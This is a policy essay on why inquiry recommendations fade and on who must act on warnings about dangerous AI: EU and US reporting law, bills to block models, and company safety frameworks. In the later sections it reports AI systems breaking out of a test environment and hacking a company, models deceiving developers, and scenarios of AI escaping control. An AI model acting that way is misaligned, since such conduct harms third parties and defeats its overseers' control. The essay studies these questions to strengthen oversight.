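The 9/11 Commission published 41 recommendations in July 2004. By December Congress had passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the Director of National Intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. The commission had wanted the director to control the agencies' budgets and senior appointments. The Pentagon's allies in Congress resisted, and the Act gave the director weaker powers and protected the authority of cabinet departments.

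After the 9/11 Commission closed in August 2004, its ten members formed a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to continue their work with "a tiny staff" (Government Executive, *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations*, 2006). In December 2005 they published a short final report centred on a one-page report card (Falkenrath, *9/11 Commission*, 2005). The government received five Fs, twelve Ds and two incompletes (The Week, *Bad report card*). It got a single A-minus, for its work against terrorist financing, and Bs or Cs for the other 21 recommendations.

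The format worked well as publicity. Newspapers could print the grades without explaining intelligence policy, and the White House issued its own account of progress on the same day. But the former commissioners were grading the government on whether it had followed their own advice, so the grades could not measure whether the advice was good.

The group closed at the end of that month, but the Democrats promised to enact the unfinished recommendations if they won Congress in 2006. They won, and the following year they passed a second Act. Among other things, it made the government disclose the total intelligence budget and tied more security grants to risk, two subjects that had received an F on the report card. The report card gave the Democrats a specific list to work from, but it may not have caused them to pass the Act, since they had other reasons to do so.

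Congress was much slower to reform itself. The commission had asked it to concentrate oversight of intelligence and homeland security in fewer committees, but Congress never fully did so. The change would have taken influence from many legislators.

A reform can be enacted and still not help. Ten years after the September 11 attacks, Zegart credited the reforms with major successes, including the killing of bin Laden, but thought that some had created "more red tape and fatigue than results".

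### Reforms invented twice

In 2006 James Marchio joined the office that checks American intelligence reports against the analytic standards required by the 2004 Act. When he researched the origins of those standards, he found that in the early 1970s the agencies had begun reviewing the quality of their own reports, trying new methods and looking for better ways to express uncertainty. Many of these initiatives disappeared, and the agencies had to rediscover them after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons.

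One of them depended heavily on William Colby, the director who also wanted an official challenge to every consensus. Colby had his staff draw up a list of Key Intelligence Questions and measure how well the agencies answered them, and at what cost. In January 1976 his staff reported that the agencies had satisfactorily answered about two-thirds of the previous year's questions. Colby left office at the end of that month. By July the senior officers who had helped run the evaluation wanted it "interred with a stake through its heart", according to a memo that Marchio found. The *Review of National Intelligence*, a separate publication that reviewed the agencies' work, ceased in August, about eighteen months after its first issues.

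Ending the evaluation may have been right. Its managers never agreed on how much data to collect, and the agencies had to start answering the questions before anyone had decided how to judge the answers. But later officials could have learned from these mistakes if somebody had kept applying the lessons.

The standards introduced after 2004 have lasted much longer. Marchio led a revision of them in 2014 and was still evaluating analysis when he published his book in 2026. Unlike the experiments of the 1970s, the standards had a basis in law. But the September 11 attacks were also a far greater shock than anything the agencies had faced in that decade, so the legal basis does not fully explain why the standards lasted.

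### Britain and Australia

Nobody can give a reliable implementation rate for British inquiries as a whole, because for most of their history the government kept no central record of their recommendations. In 2017 Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 68 public inquiries since 1990 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six. In January 2025 Alexis Jay, who chaired the inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, said that the government had not fully implemented any of the 20 final recommendations she made in October 2022.

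Australians have studied repeated inquiries and recommendations more closely. Kevin Tolhurst, a fire ecologist, counted at least 57 official inquiries and reviews about bushfires between 1939 and the fires of 2019–20. A team led by Lyndsey Cole examined 55 Australian reviews of fires, floods and other emergencies since 2009. The team sorted the reviews' 1,336 recommendations into 32 themes, many of which recurred from one review to the next.

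An inquiry may repeat a recommendation that a government already followed, because the work is never finished. Undergrowth returns after a controlled burn, new residents move in who have never seen a fire, and volunteers need training every year. A useful database would therefore separate advice that nobody followed from advice that people followed and later abandoned.

### Why reforms fade

Public attention falls quickly after a disaster. The economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9% after they were flooded and returned to its earlier level within about nine years. A minister who has never experienced the danger has less reason to remember it than the people in those communities, and usually moves to another job well before nine years have passed.

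Staff turnover does similar damage inside an organisation. A reform often depends on one sponsor, as Colby's did, and a successor gains little by defending someone else's project. The people who understood why a rule existed also leave, and their replacements may see it as pointless paperwork.

Budget cuts and more urgent problems threaten work with no immediate product. Nine of the twelve studies in Zegart's count called for more aggressive human intelligence, but by the late 1990s the CIA's clandestine service had cut its overseas staff by nearly a third, because funding for all intelligence had shrunk after the Cold War. Just as understandably, pandemic planners in Britain moved to Brexit work because that emergency was closer.

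Agencies that would lose power under a reform can often wait for the pressure to fade. The Agranat Commission dissolved and ministers lost interest, so Israeli military intelligence did not have to rebut the commission's arguments. Zegart blames failed reforms on resistance within agencies, the career interests of politicians and officials, and a fragmented system of government in which many people can block a change. If she is right, replacing a few stubborn officials would not help much.

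A quiet period can also make a reform look unnecessary. Suppose a disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year, and a warning office would prevent half of such disasters. The chance of a disaster-free decade is about 74% without the office and 86% with it. Since ten quiet years are likely either way, a budget committee can learn very little from them about whether the office is worth keeping.

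California had this problem with its pandemic supplies. In 2006, worried about bird flu, the state began a programme costing more than $200 million that included three mobile hospitals and 2,400 ventilators. In 2011, nine years before Covid-19 arrived, the state faced a large deficit and stopped paying to maintain them, which saved at most $5.8 million a year. The hospitals had never been used, which was a reason to ask how many the state needed but didn't show that it would never need them.

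### What slows the decay

A statute makes a reform harder to abolish quietly. A director could close the American warning post in 2011 because it rested only on a directive, but closing the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would take an Act of Congress. But a statute cannot guarantee money or staff. On the 9/11 Commission's advice, Congress created a board to protect civil liberties in counterterrorism. Congress made the board independent in 2007, but it then had too few members to operate until 2012. It lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump removed three members. A better law would let members stay until their successors arrive and set a minimum number of staff.

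Follow-up bodies keep someone working on an inquiry's recommendations after it closes. After bushfires killed 173 people in 2009, the state of Victoria appointed Neil Comrie, a former police chief, as an independent monitor. He reported publicly on the state's progress with the royal commission's 67 recommendations, and a 2011 law gave the job a legal basis. He also questioned the recommendation to burn at least 5% of public land every year to reduce fuel for fires. An area target encourages managers to burn large, remote blocks instead of smaller ones near towns, where burning is harder but protects more people. Victoria later replaced it with a target based on risk. If the monitor's job had been only to check whether recommendations were completed, he would have pressed the state to meet the area target.

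An inquiry can also stay open to do the follow-up itself. The chairman of Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry, Brian Langstaff, held further hearings in May 2025 about delays in compensating victims, a year after his main report. He published an additional report that July, and ministers promptly accepted several changes. The inquiry's direct involvement gave the follow-up unusual authority, but few inquiries could keep their lawyers and staff for the decade or more that some reforms take.

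A cheaper option is to track recommendations publicly, and the case for this is especially strong in Britain. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people. In 2013 the coroner asked the government to clarify its guidance on fire safety in buildings. The minister met his duty to respond by promising a review, but the government had not finished it when a fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people in June 2017. The Grenfell inquiry called for a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees, with the action taken on each, and in February 2025 the government agreed to create one. The record will be most useful if it shows when officials have missed a deadline, and if someone outside the responsible department decides when an action is complete.

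INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, has proposed a national oversight mechanism, an independent public body that would collect recommendations made after deaths involving the state, analyse the replies and check what officials did. A House of Lords committee suggested in 2024 that Parliament should instead set up a permanent committee on public inquiries. These proposals would work well together. An independent body would have the staff to notice that five coroners had reported the same danger, while a parliamentary committee could question the minister in public. Britain already divides the work this way for public spending, where the National Audit Office investigates and the Public Accounts Committee takes up its reports.

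Neither body would need the power to force ministers to comply. They would need to be selective, because checking thousands of recommendations equally would create a lot of paperwork and make the important ones easy to miss. They should also be able to drop advice that is outdated or was wrong from the start.

Regular exercises help reforms survive staff turnover because each new group of officials has to practise. Japan holds disaster drills every year on 1 September, the anniversary of the 1923 earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo, so nobody has to decide each year whether the danger still deserves attention. But British officials did not fix serious weaknesses that their pandemic exercises had exposed. Exercises work better when failure has consequences, as it does for operators of American nuclear plants, who have to satisfy a regulator.

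Governments need to be able to close offices that have outlived their purpose. But the law could require whoever wants to close a warning office to give the legislature several months' notice, name the person who will take over each duty, and report a year later on whether that person has done the work. Such a requirement would have made officials say who was responsible for warning the president after the American warning post was abolished, though it would not have prevented the abolition.

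## Who can warn about AI dangers, and who must act

The first laws on reporting dangers from advanced AI took effect in 2025 and 2026. They mostly require developers to report harm that has already happened. An outsider who discovers a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it can usually report it to an official, but almost no official has to reply. In the European Union, an official can then make the developer withdraw the model, while in the United States no statute clearly gives anyone that power. In December 2026, the US government did act on one early warning from companies about weaknesses in encryption, although apparently no reporting law had required them to give it.

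### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025 their developers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A code of practice sets firmer deadlines for the developers that signed it, which include most of the large Western ones but not Meta. A first report is due within:

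- two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption
- five days after a serious security breach, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- ten days after a death
- fifteen days after other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can warn earlier, by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" with the facts and its reasons if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model. It can also tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these instructions requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

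These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The weak point is that the Commission may use its powers after a qualified alert but doesn't have to. The EU AI Act also sets no deadline for it to decide or explain itself to the scientific panel. By contrast, EU law gives anyone who receives a recommendation from an air accident investigator 90 days to answer.

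### American states and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

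The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights or loss of control if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A similar hack that injured nobody would probably not count unless it involved such deception.

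SB 53 does require some reporting before harm occurs. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. But the office cannot stop a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaking the law's reporting and transparency rules.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

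The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with their developers. Both can report dangers they find to their own governments and to the developer, but neither has statutory power to block a release.

American practice may be stricter than the law. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name his sources or explain what legal power officials used. If he is right, the federal government already has something close to the authority to compel companies. But outsiders cannot tell what finding would trigger its use, how long a review takes or how a company could appeal.

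The public arrangement is voluntary. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe how six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The timetable also leaves open whether an auditor who found something alarming would have to tell the government.

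| Who may warn | Who receives it | Deadline for warning | Is a reply due? | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, EU | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Act sets no deadline | European Commission |
| Scientific panel, EU | AI Office | None | The Act sets no deadline | European Commission |
| Developers, California | Cal OES, or a suitable authority if life is at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours | No | No express power |
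| Public, California | Cal OES | None | No | No express power |
| Developers, New York, from 1 January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | No express power |
| Risk staff at developers, California | Managers, the attorney general or federal authorities | None | Large developers must give monthly updates on internal reports | No express power |
| CAISI and the UK institute | The developer and their own government | Set by agreement, if at all | Set by agreement, if at all | No statutory power |

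### Employees who report dangers

Employees often know about a danger before any outside tester, and they risk the most by reporting it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them enough. Those laws mostly cover people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories involved no illegal act.

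SB 53 partly answers this. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and send the reports to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. These are among the few duties in AI law to respond to a warning, and they fall on the company instead of the state.

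But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover outside evaluators, because they are not employees. A salesperson who discovers a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as staff. National authorities and companies with 50 or more workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. A junior engineer who reports a breach to a national regulator therefore has a stronger right to an answer than the AI Act gives the Commission's scientific panel. The AI Office opened its own confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

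Congress has passed no equivalent law. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups were still asking the Senate to consider AI whistleblower protections.

### Following one warning

Suppose an independent evaluator finds that a model already on sale can give a moderately skilled attacker most of what they need to shut down a regional power grid. Nobody has attempted such an attack yet. The evaluator tells the developer two hours later, and the developer disputes the result.

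| Hours after the finding | European Union | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator has no duty to report | The same | The same |
| 2: the developer learns of it | No incident report due, because no harm has occurred | The same | No general reporting duty |
| 24: the evaluator contacts officials | The panel may send an alert; the Commission may test the model | Cal OES may read the report | CAISI or the NSA may test the model |
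| 72: attackers use the model to cut the power | A signatory of the code must report by hour 120, if the disruption counts as irreversible | Probably no report due if people directed the attack | Still no general duty on the developer |
| Power to stop the model | The Commission can require restriction or withdrawal, with fines for refusal | None | No specific statute; officials can apply pressure |

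In Europe, the evaluator's best course is to persuade members of the scientific panel, who would need to write and agree on a reasoned alert. The Commission would then probably want to test the model itself, because the Act lets it require safety measures when its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. All this could take weeks. Signatories to the code of practice are supposed to reassess a model when new evidence undermines their reasons for thinking its risks acceptable, so the developer may move faster, although it disputes the evidence.

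California's law hardly applies. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It also includes expert-level help with making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, but not help with planning a cyberattack. So even after the blackout, the developer could argue that no critical safety incident had occurred.

Federal officials might respond fastest, since an evaluator who called the right person at the NSA could get a test started that afternoon. Whether the evaluator knows that person is a matter of luck. If the test confirmed the danger, officials could ask the developer to switch off the relevant abilities, and most developers would probably agree. A developer that refused might face a claim under a general emergency statute, but it could keep selling the model while it fought the claim in court.

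The grid operator has much stricter duties than the developer. Under American reliability standards, power companies must report a serious cyber incident within an hour of identifying it. But they would describe the attack, and might not mention an AI model for days.

In the EU and California, the incident deadlines start when harm occurs or becomes imminent, so they produce tactical warnings at best. The evaluator had three days available, but no law required anyone to use them.

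### The encryption warning of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI test unreleased models on cryptography to learn what the models can do. In 2026, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

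VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These talks began in the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, but it is unclear whether all of them paused.

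On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA published advice telling the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). This type of encryption is designed to resist quantum computers and uses different mathematics from the methods now in wide use. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, organisations were to list the public-key algorithms they used, modernise their key-management systems, and decide what to do about equipment they could not update.

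The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Late that evening, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cloudflare, endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote that the company had received a briefing but could not yet give all the details.

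Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but that the public "should not worry about their bank account security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for organisations to convert their most important systems.

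The public part went badly. On Monday 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack against the *new* encryption standards, so readers of Wednesday's advice could not tell which discovery it was about. Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the process "messy and confusing" and describes how people speculated in the absence of details. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and by Saturday an American official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

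Keeping the method secret was reasonable, since a full account might have helped attackers. But the agencies could have said on Wednesday that their advice was unrelated to Monday's papers. The companies said so on Saturday, apparently without revealing any secrets.

### Why officials acted

The NSA issued its advice sooner than even the companies had expected, but months after the private talks began. Outsiders can't measure the delay because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The NSA's action was also only advice, and most of the work of replacing old encryption remains to be done. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027.

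Still, officials took the warning seriously without waiting for a disaster, partly because they could check it. A mathematical weakness either exists or doesn't, and the NSA employs people who can tell. Two companies had also found weaknesses separately, which is better evidence than one company's word. A warning that a model might deceive its developers is harder to check, because experts may disagree for months about what a test result means.

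The remedy was also ready, because strategic warning about quantum computers had led to plans that officials now used against a different danger. The US standards agency had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and a presidential order in June 2026 had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems. New equipment for national security systems already had to use the new methods from 1 January 2027. Under the cost-loss rule, *C* was therefore only the extra cost of doing planned work sooner, so even a small chance of a serious break justified acting.

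Anthropic and OpenAI also had little to lose by giving the warning. They were telling other organisations to replace old encryption, and neither company had to give up a product. A developer whose own model was the danger would have a strong reason to doubt the evidence or to keep testing for another month. The request to pause research did affect the companies, and cooperation on it was less complete. In their joint statement, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

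The NSA's role as the main recipient is also slightly concerning, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them and may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret. It warned people in this case, but a company with a similar finding next year would have no guarantee that the agency would do so again.

### Four proposals for a power to block models

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider and had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government some power to block dangerous models. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

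| Proposal | Who tests | Power to block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency halt orders | Remain |
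| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who need no licence | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Draft would override some |

The proposals differ most in what happens if an official does nothing. The MONITOR Act requires developers to get approval before a release, so inaction blocks it, while the other three proposals generally let the release go ahead. A licensing system is therefore safer when officials are slow or timid, but an understaffed regulator could hold up dozens of harmless models. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsored the MONITOR Act, had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

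Requiring approval before release would not by itself have helped with the hypothetical grid warning, because that model was already on sale. The emergency halt orders in the SAFE AI Act would have suited that case better, and Hashim and colleagues expect the Commerce Secretary to have this power almost immediately after the bill passes. Most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later, a delay they consider the bill's biggest problem. But no order can retrieve a model whose weights the public has already downloaded, so for those models only a check before release works.

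Anthropic's requirement that the government go to court to stop a model is a reasonable safeguard. If the government could stop any model on its own authority, it could punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours, and VandeHei's report of unexplained rejections gives that worry some support. A judge would at least make officials produce evidence.

The difficulty is the word "imminent". Suppose delaying a model for a month costs $500 million and would avoid a loss of $50 billion if the danger is real. Under the cost-loss rule, officials should order the delay if the probability of danger is above 1%. A court that required a better-than-even chance of danger would be acting as if the delay cost $25 billion. Requiring imminence would also often mean blocking a model too late, because evidence tends to become clear only when little time is left. As a compromise, an official could halt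 a model at once, but the order would expire after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it.

Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft as weaker than the main bill then before Congress. They also objected to its wording on overriding state laws, which Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite. ARI and its allies want the government rather than companies to set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits and no loss of state powers. They argue that the summer's incidents showed that companies disclose only what they choose to when openness is voluntary.

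Others worry about fifty states each setting their own rules. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place. The White House has so far preferred self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

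Who tests a model matters as much as the power to block it. An independent organisation that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to fail their models. Government evaluators avoid that problem, but they need skills that few agencies have. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the best models. If that is right, a new office in the Commerce Department would start without this ability, and the SAFE AI Act would need to fund salaries high enough to recruit people who have it.

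### Proposals for an AI warning body

None of these bills is mainly about receiving warnings. Researchers have proposed bodies that would be.

The most detailed design is in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It borrows from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix. A central coordinator in the government would receive reports of dangerous AI abilities from developers and outside researchers, decide which ones matter, and send those to the "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce that particular harm. Reports about pathogens and reports about power grids would go to different groups.

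The encryption warning followed roughly this route without a formal coordinator. Companies told the NSA and CAISI, the British agency learned of it through classified channels, and at least one infrastructure company received a briefing. This supports the basic idea, but the companies already had contacts in Washington, and the NSA knew who ran the systems at risk. An independent evaluator with a finding about power grids has neither advantage, so a public coordinator with a known telephone number would help such people most.

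AI evaluators cannot rely on the deadlines that computer security researchers use. Those researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw, then publish it whether or not it has been fixed. The threat of publication is much of the reason software makers act, but an AI evaluator cannot responsibly threaten to publish instructions for blacking out a city. A coordinator for AI would need another way to get developers and agencies to respond. O'Brien and colleagues' clearinghouse would mainly pass information on, which would improve detection and delivery but could leave the warning-response gap as wide as before.

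Evaluators also take a legal risk. A good test requires trying to misuse a model, which developers' terms of service often prohibit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer a "safe harbor" by promising not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose responsibly. A warning body will hear less from outside evaluators until they have that protection. Ideally it would be in law, because a company can withdraw a promise.

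Other researchers have focused on the response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines whether the US government could detect and handle three emergencies: a system that escapes human control, foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who get past a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. As in good emergency planning elsewhere, the researchers consider who would notice each event and what those people could do next. In 2025, researchers at RAND Europe did similar work on how governments would detect a loss-of-control incident, escalate it to higher authorities and contain it.

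Plans like these are cheap, and a government could write them before it settles any argument about licensing. They would also expose gaps in authority. An official rehearsing the power-grid case would quickly discover that nobody had clear authority to take the model off sale, and could ask Congress for it before a real emergency.

A permanent emergency body is harder to justify on its own. If it dealt only with AI catastrophes, it might have little to do for years, the problem that weakened the Watch Committee. Handling ordinary AI incidents too would keep its staff in practice and show how often alarming findings prove true, but the daily work could crowd out the search for larger dangers. Placing the body beside the NSA would give it technical skill and access to secrets but make it hard for outside researchers or foreign governments to trust. CAISI is easier to approach but has less power.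 The encryption warning needed both agencies. This suggests creating a public office that receives reports and has a guaranteed right to call on the NSA's experts.

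## Setting thresholds for AI in advance

A public office that receives warnings about AI would still need to know what finding should stop a model. No law yet sets a level of AI ability at which a developer must stop, so companies have written their own thresholds. These have led to precautions. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally before it ever had to keep it, and OpenAI built a model that may have reached the highest danger level in the company's rules before those rules specified what safeguards such a model needed.

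### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's written plan for handling dangerous abilities in its most advanced models. It has the same parts as any other trigger point: a capability threshold, a test for it, a safeguard or halt required when a model crosses the threshold, and someone who decides.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model crosses it if it gives a novice with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Staff first run automated tests with scores agreed beforehand. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests by outside experts. If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must guard the model against theft and misuse before releasing it. The group can only make recommendations;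 OpenAI's leaders make the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. People came to call the idea an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will take certain precautions before going further. Holden Karnofsky promoted it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The idea appeals because people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on what to do if they do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among the features they share.

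### What three companies have promised

The table compares OpenAI's framework with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices | Enough help for groups with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
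| AI that does AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates a research team's work at similar cost |
| Test | Overall judgement in a risk report every three to six months, with no fixed tests | Automated tests with preset scores, then judgement | Early-warning tests with alert levels below the threshold |
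| What is due | The company's own planned safeguards; delay in two competitive situations | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A written safety argument before release and, for AI research abilities, before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |
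| If a rival is careless | No promise to delay | May lower its safeguards, under conditions | Adoption may depend on what others do |

All three companies allow themselves to do less if others do less. OpenAI would first have to confirm that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It could then lower its own safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it admitted the change publicly, and it remained more protective than the rival. These are good conditions, but the last is a low standard when the rival is reckless.

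Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic would then have to match their precautions. Both situations depend on facts about rivals' unreleased work, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. The most likely situation is a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it would "strongly consider" doing so.

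### Thresholds reached in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3, its third level of safeguards, which it had not used before. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that this one could help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not established that it could. It added systems that block dangerous questions and answers, and tightened security around the model's weights.

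OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the system had reached the High threshold for biology but applied the safeguards anyway. That year, Google DeepMind's early-warning tests also raised an alert about Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to help with cyberattacks. The company began testing for this ability more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

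These decisions are encouraging because the companies treated doubt as a reason to act. But the precautions also required fairly little sacrifice. Both Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent launched with the new safeguards in place, so neither company had to hold back a product to respect its threshold.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI faced a harder choice in August 2026 with a model called Astra. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

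| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards pauses some training for two weeks. |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical. |
| 18 August | It reports that its largest planned training run is on hold and that it will revise its framework. |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run it had paused. |
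| 1 September | It declares Astra Critical, and its safeguards sufficient for release. |

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) instead announced a pause in those activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown that the framework required. Nobody reading the framework beforehand could have worked out which activities would stop or what would allow them to resume, although OpenAI could argue that it was writing the missing standard and stopping whatever fell short of it. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done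 so.

The threshold still seems to have made a difference. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools once it suspected that the model was Critical. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The hack of Hugging Face was probably at least as important, since it led to the two-week pause. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities at first.

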